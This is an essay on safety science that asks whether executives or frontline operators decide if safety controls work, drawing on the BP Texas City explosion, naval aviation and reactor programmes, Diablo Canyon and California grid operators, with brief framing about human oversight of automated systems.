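# Executive mandate and frontline practice in the oversight of risky automated systems

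## The question and what would count as an answer

Organisations that run hazardous technology depend on safety controls, meaning the devices, rules and checks intended to prevent or stop harmful events. Senior managers usually approve and fund these controls, while operators, engineers and supervisors carry many of them out, often far from head office. Since at least the 1980s, researchers in safety science, sociology and psychology have disagreed about which group has more influence over whether a control works when needed. This disagreement now matters to organisations that build or use artificial intelligence, where a written policy may require a person to check, overrule or halt an automated system.

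In a pipeline control room, for example, an operator watching pressure and flow readings may work under a company rule to shut the line down if an alarm is still unexplained after a set time. The pipeline company Enbridge adopted a ten-minute rule of this kind after a rupture in 1991, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). Such a rule is easier to write than to obey, because obeying it means halting deliveries over a reading that may come from a faulty instrument, then explaining the stoppage to a supervisor. An operator might obey for fear of punishment, or because colleagues on the shift would think less of anyone who waited. An operator might also wait another ten minutes. What determines whether operators obey, and how much of that do senior leaders control?

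### Terms

The executive mandate for a safety control consists of the rules, money, staffing, incentives and formal authority that senior leaders provide for it. In the control room, it includes the written time limit, the number of people on shift, and the consequences for an operator who stops the line unnecessarily. Frontline practice is what operators, engineers and their work groups actually do, including any controls they treat as their own responsibility without being ordered to.

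An engineered control works through equipment or software without anyone choosing to apply it each time, as when a valve closes by itself at low pressure. A procedural control, such as the ten-minute rule, works only if a person carries it out. People can still switch off engineered controls. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2017) recount in *Safety Culture* that before the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986, staff shut down some of the reactor's safety systems, including automatic shutdown mechanisms, to run a test.

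That accident popularised the term safety culture, which has many definitions. Most cover the values, beliefs and habits concerning safety that members of an organisation share. Safety climate is narrower. It is a workforce's shared perception of how much priority safety really gets, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The National Academies chapter *Safety Culture*, part of a US report on the offshore oil industry, describes climate as a snapshot that workers form largely by watching what managers do when production and safety conflict.

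Whether leaders can create a safety culture is disputed. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) wrote that managers tend to treat culture as something an organisation has and can therefore change, while social scientists tend to treat it as something an organisation is. Reason sided with the managers, arguing that people who adopt new practices gradually adopt the beliefs that go with them. But by the end of the chapter he conceded that an organisation could have all the components of a safety culture and still lack the culture.

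### Two models of a safety rule

In *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013), the safety researchers Andrew Hale and David Borys review the literature on workplace safety rules from 1986 onwards and find two competing models of what a rule is. In the first, experts write rules that managers impose on operators as fixed limits on their choices, and a violation is bad behaviour that managers should suppress. In the second, operators are the experts, rules are worked out locally and keep changing, and competence is largely the ability to adapt them to situations their writers did not foresee.

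Hale and Borys listed the strengths of each model, and Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022) elaborated on them in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*. Written rules from above give novices something to follow and regulators a text to check conduct against. They handle exceptions badly, because the only remedy is another rule, and the rule book grows. Local adaptation handles exceptions well, but outsiders cannot inspect unwritten rules, newcomers struggle to learn them, and it is hard to tell an expert's sound deviation from a careless one.

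Few researchers hold either model in pure form. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, leans towards structure and authority. His paper *The Use and Abuse of "Culture"* (2018) defines culture as a group's collective practices, "the way we do things around here", and argues that those practices follow from the structures leaders build to get what they want. His example is an Australian railway where trains had to run within about three minutes of the timetable. The railway sent senior managers punctuality figures twice a day, monitored drivers and penalised them for lateness, and employed a large staff solely to keep trains on time. Drivers sped to keep up, and an inquiry found that this culture of punctuality was one of the causes of a fatal accident near Sydney in 1999. Hopkins warns that investigators who name a "culture of casual compliance" as the root cause of an accident tend to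 end up blaming workers. In *Organising for Safety* he adds that campaigns to win hearts and minds seldom change a culture, because they leave the organisation's structure unchanged.

Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, gives more weight to frontline judgement. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), Dekker argued that no procedure can specify all the circumstances in which it applies, so safety depends on people skilled at judging when and how to adapt it. Workers can paralyse an employer by following every rule, which suggests that ordinary work depends on some departure from the rules. One of Dekker's cases is the airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. With smoke in the cockpit, the co-pilot wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread, the aircraft became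 uncontrollable and all 229 people on board died.

Nobody can show that the co-pilot's plan would have saved them, and Dekker does not claim that it would have. He argues that crews face a double bind, because they are blamed for rigidity if they follow the rules when they should have adapted, and for disobedience if they improvise and it goes wrong. More pressure to comply reduces failed improvisation but increases failures to adapt. Dekker recommends that organisations study the gap between procedure and practice and train people to adapt. Operators cannot order either of these themselves.

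The organisational theorist Karl Weick argued, in a passage Reason quotes, that an organisation can safely hand decisions down only after it has trained its people to start from the same assumptions. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe are known for their work on high-reliability organisations, which run a hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. They hold that decisions in these organisations pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank. Reason describes field researchers watching this happen on a US aircraft carrier. When the pace of flying rose, senior enlisted men advised commanders and steered lieutenants, and when it slackened the ordinary chain of command returned. Reason adds that the organisations in these studies were either military or had many people with military backgrounds, so strict hierarchy was in place before decisions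 were handed down.

The two sides agree that leaders matter but differ over what leaders should supply. Hopkins stresses reporting lines and consequences, while Dekker and Weick stress skill and latitude. The two sides also differ over what leaders should conclude when someone breaks a rule. Hale and Borys's companion paper (2013) proposed a compromise in which the people who must follow a rule help to write it and keep it up to date through regular discussion with their immediate supervisors. They offered this as a framework to be tested in the field.

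Hopkins also points out that management and the work group can control different habits on the same site. If workers always wear hard hats but never wear the harnesses that the rules equally require, management has probably produced the first habit and the work group the second. Only investigation will show who controls which habit.

### A control as a chain

A procedural control works only if every step succeeds. Someone has to provide a working alarm, a usable rule and enough staff. The operator has to notice that the condition for using the control has arisen. Someone then has to be free and willing to act, and the action has to work.

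The following figures are invented. Suppose the control is properly in place for 90% of line leaks. When it is, the operator notices the problem 80% of the time. After noticing, the operator feels free to stop the line, and does so, 40% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that a shutdown always works, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 29%.

| Invented case | Provided | Noticed | Free and willing to act | Chain holds |
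|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 29% |
| Provision made perfect | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 32% |
| Freedom to act doubled | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 58% |
| More alarms and rules added | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 28% |

When a company responds to an accident with better equipment and a clearer rule, it is perfecting the provision, which gains three percentage points. Doubling the freedom to act doubles the result. In general, the gain from improving one link by a given amount is that amount multiplied by the values of all the other links, so improving a strong link achieves little while a weak one remains.

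The links are not independent, so the table does not prove that the front line matters more than the executive suite. Whether an operator feels free to stop a line depends heavily on how managers treated the last person who stopped it for a false alarm. The jump from 29% to 58% occurs at the operator's desk, but a policy change by executives may have caused it.

Engineers often protect a plant with several layers of defence, so that if one fails the next will hold. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that safety culture affects all of these supposedly independent layers. A company that gives safety a low priority may skimp on maintenance, understaff shifts and discourage stoppages all at once, so the layers tend to fail together.

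Improving one link can also damage another, as in the last row of the table. *Regulatory Overload* (Hale, Borys and Adams, 2011) cites studies of the nuclear and railway industries in which having too many rules made them less effective. If a company perfects its provision by adding so many alarms and instructions that operators notice the real problem 70% of the time instead of 80%, the chain becomes slightly weaker.

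Frontline practice also shapes what executives provide. Dekker describes aircraft mechanics who lack the right tools, parts or time and improvise to get the work done. Their supervisors see safe aircraft, conclude that the mechanics are following the procedures, and have no reason to supply what is missing. Anyone answering the question of who decides therefore has to identify the link between executives and frontline practice, and who can change it.

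### What each kind of evidence can show

Close study of a single organisation can reveal practices that no record contains. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues interviewed 12 of the 55 members of a Dutch air force squadron and identified 33 situations in which goals such as safety, productivity and obeying the rules conflicted. In 30 of the 33, the standard way of working complied with the rules but did not achieve the squadron's other goals. Members had devised informal routines for 22 of the situations, and 20 of these routines achieved the goals, though 12 of them broke a rule. The researchers judged that three of the rule-breaking routines slightly raised the safety risk and that two lowered it. Nobody had tested any of the routines for new dangers.

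Probably only a case study would uncover that last finding. The proportions are less reliable, because the researchers chose the squadron for its apparent skill at inventing such routines and asked people what made their jobs difficult. The interviews were therefore bound to yield situations in which the official method fell short. The study does not show how often that method works well.

Surveys lack that depth, but questionnaires of the kind associated with the psychologist Dov Zohar let researchers compare safety climate across hundreds of work groups. The National Academies chapter cites several meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies) that link a stronger safety culture to better compliance and fewer accidents. The direction of cause is harder to establish, because people at a site with few accidents may conclude that managers take safety seriously, whatever the managers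 have done. Results also depend on who responds, since senior executives consistently rate their organisation's safety culture more highly than middle managers and frontline staff do.

Accident investigators can obtain logs, recordings and interviews that no academic would get, and can sometimes reconstruct a decision minute by minute. But they arrive only after a failure. Dekker objects that departures from procedure may be just as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. If crews skip a check on 60% of shifts and the check makes no difference, investigators will still find that crews skipped it before about 60% of accidents, and the omission will look like a cause. Hindsight can also lead investigators to see violations where there were none. The international panel that reviewed Chernobyl in 1986 emphasized that operators had broken procedures, but it revised its account in 1992.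 The chief engineer had approved some of the "violations" as part of the test, and other actions had not broken any procedure.

One partial remedy is to look at a comparable site that survived. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer than Fukushima to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake in Japan, yet it shut down safely. Reiman and Rollenhagen attribute this largely to its safety culture, including a vice president who had pressed for tsunami protection decades earlier. The comparison is instructive, but it covers only two plants, and the margin at Onagawa was small. The company had built the plant 14.8 metres above sea level, and the wave there reached 14.3 metres.

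Trials deal with the problem of selection directly. Researchers randomly assign a control to some hospital wards or work sites and withhold it from others, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Trials suit frequent, countable outcomes such as infections, but they are of little use for disasters. If each plant averages one major accident in fifty years, a hundred plants can expect four in a two-year trial. A control that halved the risk would leave a second hundred with two, and chance could easily produce that gap. Researchers also cannot readily assign chief executives at random. Hale and colleagues note that it is difficult to show that even a legal requirement for a formal safety management system changes accident rates.

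A trial that finds no benefit is also ambiguous unless the researchers recorded what the staff did. The control may have been useless, or the staff may never have carried it out.

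## What senior leaders provide: rules, money, incentives and enforcement

Senior leaders decide whether a plant has controls such as a shutdown button, often years before anyone needs them. Operators on shift can decide whether to use those controls, but they have to work with what was installed.

### Structure as the source of culture

Andrew Hopkins makes the most far-reaching claim for this kind of influence. In *Organising for Safety*, he argues that structure creates culture. This argument addresses why a group behaves as it does, a question that Safe Work Australia, a government agency, highlights in its summary of his views. SafetyAtWorkBlog called the argument a radical departure from his earlier books in *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* (2019).

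Hopkins argues that people attend to what their superiors ask about, measure and pay for, and that the organisation chart determines who those superiors are. Suppose a refinery's safety engineers report to the refinery manager, whose bonus depends on output and cost. An engineer who wants to shut a unit for repairs must ask the person who writes the engineer's appraisal to lose money. Engineers who report to a head of safety outside the refinery can raise the same objection with less risk to their careers. Hopkins concludes that decentralised companies let production take precedence over safety, and he favours central control of major risks.

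When the trade magazine Safety Solutions asked him what a safety professional could do without support at the top, he said the position was hopeless and the person might as well quit. *Culture follows structure*, from England's health services safety investigators (HSSIB), similarly argues that when staff keep quiet about a danger, their silence is evidence about the system they work in, not about their character.

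### Texas City

The 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, is a good test of the argument because two investigations traced decisions there from the control room up to the board. On 23 March 2005 operators were restarting a distillation tower after a maintenance shutdown. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out, contrary to the start-up procedure. A faulty gauge showed the level falling as the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded. Liquid spurted from a vent stack and evaporated, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were contractors working in or around trailers, which BP had placed as close as 37 metres to the stack.

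Operators had a part in this failure. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, and operators had not reported it. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), traced most of the conditions they worked in back to refinery managers and to executives in London.

The tower had no automatic device to prevent overfilling, and the stack had no flare to burn the escaping gas. The federal workplace regulator had cited a similar stack at the refinery as unsafe in 1992 but withdrew the citation in a settlement. BP's engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining and marketing that they would rely where possible on "people-dependent" controls instead of new hardware. They acknowledged that this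 would leave staff with a "shrinking margin for human error" and would work only if the company invested in its people.

In 1999 BP's chief executive set a target of cutting cash costs by at least 25% within three years. The Texas City refinery nearly met the target in one year, while the head of another refinery thought the cut unsafe and refused to make it in full. Texas City's central training department shrank from 28 staff to eight. By the day of the explosion there, operators on the unit had probably worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row, and managers had not assigned the extra control-room operator that a staffing assessment recommended for start-ups. In late 2004 executives asked for another 25% cut. The head of Texas City argued that this was too deep and got less than half of the money restored.

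It is debatable how far the cuts caused the explosion. A study that BP commissioned in 2002 attributed the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. But Dittrick (2007) reported in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* that the company disagreed with parts of the Board's account, but did not say which. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chair, former Secretary of State James Baker, conducted a second inquiry. It could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety, and its terms of reference ruled out assigning blame.

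Under the bonus plan at BP's Texas City refinery, cost measures carried 50% of the weight and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which mostly captures falls, cuts and similar accidents to individuals. It gives little information about process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions). In 2004 the refinery had three major accidents and three deaths, yet managers reported their best injury rate ever and BP raised the site's bonuses. Executives had considered intervening but held off because the injury rate had improved.

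Until 2003 the refinery's bonus formula included the share of process-safety repairs and other corrective actions that staff completed on time. After managers dropped this measure, on-time completion fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager blamed the change, but the refinery was also short of money and reorganising during those years, so the bonus change may explain only part of the fall.

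Promotion also gave managers a reason to delay spending. The Texas City refinery had nine plant managers between 1997 and the Panel's report, five of them from 2001 to 2003. Consultants who surveyed the refinery weeks before the explosion observed that a manager could put off spending on equipment at little personal risk, because any consequences would probably come after that manager had left.

BP had also weakened the people whose job was to object. Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999, had a central process safety group that reported to a senior vice president. BP broke up the group and spread its work around the company. The Baker Panel concluded that this left several "weak process safety voices", while three executives who also answered for budgets and output made the important decisions about refineries. That is almost exactly the arrangement Hopkins warns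 against. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) cites Hopkins repeatedly, so its agreement with him is not fully independent, but the Panel reached a similar view from interviews with more than 700 people. The Board recommended that BP appoint a director with expertise in process safety.

Without such backing, a right to stop work is hard to use. Near the end of a maintenance shutdown in early 2004, workers at Texas City found that a furnace pipe had worn thin. The refinery restarted the unit without replacing the pipe, which then burst and caused a $30 million fire. BP's investigators described "intimidation to meet schedule and budget".

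Enforcement fell mostly on the lower ranks. After the accidents of 2004, refinery managers introduced a disciplinary programme for workers who knowingly broke rules, although BP's internal auditors had found that leadership was the most common weakness across its businesses. After the explosion, BP dismissed three hourly workers and three junior supervisors. It put the plant manager on paid leave, and the chief executive's bonus for 2005 was 40% lower than the year before. The federal regulator fined BP $21 million for 301 violations, but it had not prioritised planned process-safety inspections of the refinery beforehand.

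### What the workforce thought

In May 2006 the Panel surveyed employees and contractors at all five of BP's US refineries, asking them to respond to 65 statements about process safety. Of 10,298 people, 7,451 (72%) replied. One statement was that people could challenge refinery management over a process safety issue without fear of the consequences. Another was that after an incident, management cared more about correcting the hazard than about assigning blame. The figures are the percentages who disagreed.

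| Refinery | Can challenge management: operators | Can challenge management: operations managers | Hazard before blame: operators | Hazard before blame: operations managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 14 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Whiting | 16 | 5 | 25 | 7 |
| Carson | 21 | 8 | 16 | 5 |
| Texas City | 43 | 22 | 46 | 17 |
| Toledo | 52 | 24 | 50 | 5 |

Operators were more negative than operations managers at every site. At Toledo, half the operators thought blame came first, but only one in twenty managers agreed, so asking managers alone would have missed the problem.

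In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt (2007) responded to the Panel's findings by saying that safety culture is created at the top. The survey only partly supports this. All five refineries had the same chief executive and the same corporate system of performance contracts, yet operators at Toledo and Cherry Point differed by 38 percentage points on challenging management, a wider gap than between operators and managers at any single refinery. The Panel thought that the good cultures at Cherry Point and Carson largely dated from before BP bought the two refineries from another oil company, ARCO. If so, habits formed under ARCO's structure outlasted it, and BP's structure had not yet replaced them.

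The survey took place more than a year after the explosion and had no earlier survey or outside benchmark for comparison, so it cannot show what people thought in 2005. Toledo's result looks worse in hindsight because two workers died there in a naphtha fire in 2022, an accident that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects with Texas City. But one accident at one refinery sixteen years later is weak evidence that the survey could predict accidents.

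### Two cases for authority from above

The US Navy's reactor programme comes closest to the arrangement Hopkins recommends. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it from the late 1940s until 1982. He personally interviewed officers who wanted to join, kept his own representatives in shipyards, and required captains of nuclear ships to write to him directly. He held posts in both the Navy and the civilian atomic energy agency, so a commander who wanted a ship sooner could not easily overrule him. His successors kept the dual role. One of them, Admiral Frank Bowman, later sat on the Baker Panel, whose report describes the programme's safety record as exemplary over 128 million miles of travel since 1953. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, but investigators attributed neither loss to a reactor accident.

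In *Culture and High Reliability Organizations* (1995), Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender gave formal authority only part of the credit for the success of the Navy's reactor programme. They argued that the hierarchy worked because selection, long training and shared experience had given crews common knowledge and standards, and that the hierarchy in turn maintained those standards. The case supports a strong claim for leaders, who in effect built the frontline practice they wanted. But the Navy could choose its people, train them for years and give them orders, and it did not have to make a profit from its reactors.

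Commercial nuclear utilities had no common commander, and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body with many former Navy staff, and agreed to let it inspect them. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how it works. Inspection teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, watch a plant at work. The institute grades the plant and reports the grade to the company's chief executive. It does not publish the grades, but it discloses them at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives.

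A poor grade from the institute carries no fine, but it embarrasses a chief executive in front of other chief executives, whose opinion he probably values most. They have reason to care about his grade because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them, which is why Rees's book is titled *Hostages of Each Other*. The institute thus puts pressure on someone who controls his company's budgets, staffing and promotions, whereas at Texas City discipline fell on the operators, who could not buy a flare.

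The institute can also go over that person's head. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had slept on duty. The institute, which had criticised the plant for years, told the company its corporate management was at fault, and the chairman and the president both soon left. Peer pressure probably works better when everyone present knows that a government agency can close the plant.

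US nuclear plants ran more safely and reliably in the decades after 1979, but the Commission tightened its own rules and utilities improved their training over the same period, so nobody can say how much the grades contributed. The institute's inspectors also missed some problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a liner about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The institute had been inspecting the plant for about two decades, and the owner had recently persuaded the Commission to let the plant run for several weeks past a proposed inspection deadline.

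### Orders without effect

BP's management system contained 91 mandatory expectations on health, safety and the environment, and in May 2001 head office issued a standard for preventing catastrophic releases. Managers at Texas City reviewed the standard, decided that their existing programme already covered it, and made no changes.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this pattern in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because regulators, professions and the public expect them, and that having the rules earns approval whether or not they help with the work. When the rules get in the way of the work, managers can keep both by separating them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave the work to the people doing it, avoid inspecting it closely, and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. This lets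 the organisation look well run from outside without anyone having to settle the conflict between the rules and the work.

*Safety Culture* uses the term "mock bureaucracies" for rules that people neither respect nor enforce. Investigators found that staff at BP's Texas City refinery had ticked off critical steps in the start-up procedure without doing them, and had certified an outdated version of the procedure as current. The Baker Panel found that BP's auditors concentrated on whether legally required management systems were in place, and apparently did not use audits to learn whether those systems worked. *Safety Culture* also warns against using programmes to change workers' behaviour as a cheap substitute for investment by senior management. In 2004 Texas City recorded 48,000 observations of workers under such a programme, which seldom examined equipment or management.

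The Panel thought that head office had sent the refineries so many well-meant programmes that "initiative overload" may have harmed process safety, so more orders would not necessarily have helped.

Supporters of top-down authority can reply that BP's mandate was weak, so its failure is little evidence about strong ones. Executives asked for safety in their policies but for lower costs through budgets and bonuses. If a mandate includes budgets and pay as well as policy, Texas City's managers did most of what executives in London asked of them. This is a persuasive reading of the case, but as a general defence it risks being true by definition, because after any accident someone can find an incentive that worked against safety and call the mandate weak.

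To test this reply, researchers would have to grade the mandate before finding out whether anyone followed the rules. They could record how much of a manager's bonus depends on process safety, whom the head of safety reports to, how many repairs are overdue, and what happened to the last few people who halted production. The reply would be weakened if sites with high grades often ignored their controls, or if compliance were unrelated to the grades. The fall in completed repairs after BP changed its bonus formula slightly supports it. The variation across the five refineries counts against the simplest version, in which the board's choices determine compliance. A defender could say that BP gave refinery managers wide discretion, so each site had its own mandate, but then the deciding influence would lie with the refineries rather than the board.

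The Panel's survey did not measure what each refinery manager did differently, so it cannot settle the point. Studies that compare safety-climate surveys with engineering audits plant by plant come closer. Randomised government inspections can test the effect of enforcement by a regulator, but not by a chief executive.

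## What operators provide: judgement, shared habits and the right to stop

Much of the evidence for operators' influence comes from fieldwork that three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began in the mid-1980s. Todd La Porte was a political scientist who had flown for the Marine Corps, Gene Rochlin had trained as a physicist, and Karlene Roberts studied organisational behaviour. Most earlier research had started from disasters, but the Berkeley group wanted to know how some equally hazardous organisations avoided them. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that they began with the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and Diablo Canyon, a Californian nuclear plant owned by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E).

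The team knew too little about these places to write a useful questionnaire, so they relied on watching people work. According to Bourrier's *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011), they went to sea on the carriers for five to ten days at a time over three years. One member might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge.

### Authority on an aircraft carrier

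Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found that flight operations on a warship relied much less on formal orders and salutes than they had expected. Officers from the squadrons, maintenance crews and weapons teams argued out the next day's flying in person and by phone, and a superior settled the matter by direct order only when they reached an impasse. On deck, even the lowest-ranked sailor could suspend flight operations without asking anyone, and had a duty to do so if he saw the need. His superiors might criticise the decision afterwards, but they did not penalise him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him publicly if he was right. This recognised right to halt work or a system without first asking a superior is called stop authority.

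In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini described the shift that Reason reported, in which authority moves from the chain of command in quiet periods to the most skilled people in busy ones. Researchers call this shift "deference to expertise". La Porte and Consolini also identified a third mode, in which crews respond to a familiar emergency, such as a fire on deck, by taking up roles they have rehearsed. Air traffic controllers behaved similarly. As one controller's screen filled with aircraft, colleagues gathered round to watch for conflicts and offer suggestions, while the controller stayed in charge.

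Senior officers had already put in place much of what made this freedom safe. Almost the whole crew of a carrier is replaced about every forty months, so training never stops, and Rochlin and colleagues compared the ship to one gigantic school. The Navy's flight manuals forbid actions that have caused accidents before, but give little guidance on how to do the job well. Rank also helped, because sailors with a clear rank can argue without competing for position. When the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from one carrier's preparation for deployment, the researchers saw higher risks to crew and equipment.

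The Navy also paid for several people to check the same thing. A landing aircraft catches a cable, and crews must set four engines to brake it according to the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening as the settings are called. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, with no record of a wrong setting that caused the loss of an aircraft. That record is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three such errors per million settings. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years, which the researchers put at roughly one per million.

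Both sides of the argument can therefore cite the carriers. Sailors had wide discretion, as Dekker and Weick would hope, but within limits the Navy had set and with training and spare staff it had paid for. Roberts describes the managers' part as "management by exception", in which they leave operational decisions to people closer to the work, keep watching, and step in only when they see something about to go wrong. The watching is essential. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a post on the blog Understanding Society, warns that leaders who attend to the big picture instead of the quality of operations are likely to preside over a disaster eventually.

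### Negotiated procedures and an improvised grid

Staff judgement also shaped the rules at Diablo Canyon, although its 4,303 written procedures make the plant look like the opposite of a carrier deck. Staff had revised some of those procedures as many as 27 times, according to a National Safety Council book review that also gives the total. Paul Schulman, a political scientist who joined the Berkeley group, explained the revisions in *The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability* (1993). Departments such as operations, maintenance and engineering had different ideas about how the plant might fail, and they negotiated each procedure among themselves. Schulman called this range of views "conceptual slack" and thought it protected the plant, because each procedure had to survive objections from people worried about different things.

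The rule book at Diablo Canyon combined the two models of a rule that Hale and Borys described, since it was written and binding and the people who used it kept changing it. Bourrier later compared several nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon, and found that workers at some often adjusted the rules informally, while workers at others seldom did. She attributed the difference to how each plant was organised. One plausible reason is that workers who can get a bad procedure corrected quickly have less need to work round it. Her finding supports Hopkins's view that structure produces habits, though the structure here gives workers a say in the rules.

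A nuclear plant can keep out many surprises because it has guards at the gate and runs at steady output, but the people balancing an electricity grid must cope with weather, failed generators and changing demand. In *High Reliability Management*, Roe and Schulman studied the control room of the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid. *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure* (2017) describes four ways of working that operators move between as conditions change.

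| Mode | Conditions | What operators do |
|---|---|---|
| Just in case | Steady grid, many options | Explore options in advance |
| Just in time | Unstable grid, many options | Invent or improvise responses |
| Just for now | Unstable grid, few options | Apply quick fixes at high risk |
| Just this way | Emergency, options nearly gone | Impose one plan on everyone in the network |

Operators have the most latitude when they have the most options. In the last mode, they restrict what everyone else can do. Senior managers may have little to add at such moments. After the 1989 earthquake in the San Francisco area, the PG&E director responsible for restoring power to customers explained the success by saying "mainly we supervisors just stayed the hell out of the way".

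Grid operators also handled conditions that designers had not foreseen. In October 2004 the California system operator introduced software that chose the cheapest set of power plants to run every five minutes, partly to reduce the need for dispatchers' judgement. Schulman (2015), in *Transitioning to Autonomy*, reports that early errors were obvious, including an order for five million megawatts, about a hundred times the state's peak demand. Later errors were harder to spot, and operators could no longer follow the logic of some orders. They began entering deliberately skewed demand forecasts so that the software would issue orders they considered sensible. An auditor might have called this falsifying data, but the software engineers used the workarounds to tune the program.

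### Using the right to stop

Stopping work costs much more in a nuclear plant during refuelling than on an aircraft carrier, where a pilot who cannot land usually flies round and tries again. During refuelling, workers open the reactor and face a higher risk of radiation exposure. La Porte and Thomas (1993), in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, report that radiation protection staff at Diablo Canyon could and should halt the work if they saw a dangerous practice, and that nobody could appeal their decision. Each reactor earned about $2.4 million a day at full power, so a stoppage that delayed the restart was expensive. Staff admitted that calling a stoppage could be awkward.

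La Porte and Thomas found that Diablo Canyon set itself stricter standards than the regulator required, though they had thought it plausible that managers would press staff to relax the standards. One radiation manager greeted federal inspectors with a list of the plant's four or five worst problems. The manager knew that the regulator could impose heavy fines or close the plant, so stopping a job could cost less than a violation. La Porte and Thomas warn that Diablo Canyon was one well-run plant and might not represent the industry.

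Many companies in construction, energy and mining tell all their workers that they may stop any job they think unsafe, but workers often carry on anyway. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber et al., 2018) examines what helps and hinders people in stopping work for safety. As the title suggests, stopping holds up work, but a worker may also hesitate because a justified stop usually looks like a mistake afterwards.

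Suppose a stop costs a company $1.2 million, half a day's revenue from one Diablo Canyon reactor, and the accident a worker fears would cost $1 billion (an invented figure). On average the company gains from stopping whenever the chance of the accident is above about one in 830 ($1.2 million divided by $1 billion). A worker who stops exactly at that threshold will interrupt the job about 830 times for every accident prevented, and in all but one of those cases nothing would have happened anyway. A manager who judges each stop by whether the danger proved real will therefore discourage stops that the company should want. The Navy's promise not to punish wrong calls addresses this problem directly.

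Workers' incentives also differ from the company's. A contractor who stops a job may lose the next contract, while most of the benefit of an avoided accident goes to the company and to people who will never know about it. Many operators at Texas City thought it risky to challenge management, and a written right to stop would not have removed that fear.

Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had the right to stop work. On 20 April 2010 the crew tested the pressure in the well and got readings from which they should have realised it was not sealed. They accepted an experienced colleague's mistaken explanation and went on to the next step. The well blew out and killed 11 people. Deferring to apparent expertise did not protect the crew. Fear was probably not the main problem, since in terms of the chain described earlier, they had permission to act but did not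 recognise that they should.

Giving everyone stop authority can also move blame downwards. The sociologist Susan Silbey, like Hopkins, argues that talk of safety culture often shifts responsibility onto low-level workers. A company that has told every worker to stop unsafe work can say after an accident that anyone could have prevented it. The carrier rule is stricter on the people in charge, because it also governs how they treat a sailor who was wrong.

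### Objections to the field studies

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the junior sailor's power is limited to aborting a landing, which almost always makes things safer because the sky around a carrier is usually empty. Pilots at a busy airport also have the right to abort a landing, but some who did so came too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. No pilot or controller had enough information to prevent this. Leveson and colleagues would let pilots keep this right, but want the airport to change its procedures or runways to make aborted landings safe.

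Leveson and colleagues also criticise frontline judgement more broadly. Operators who ignored a procedure have sometimes prevented an accident and have often caused one, and usually only hindsight shows whether ignoring it was right. They recommend training people in standard emergency responses worked out for the system as a whole. The carriers already did something close to this in emergencies, so the two camps differ less over practice than their papers imply. They still disagree about events that nobody rehearsed, where Leveson and colleagues say operators need information about the whole system before anyone can rely on their judgement.

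The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any arrangement of authority could cope with such events. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, with tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads quickly to the next with little slack. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tight coupling requires instant obedience to a central plan, and Perrow thought no organisation could provide both.

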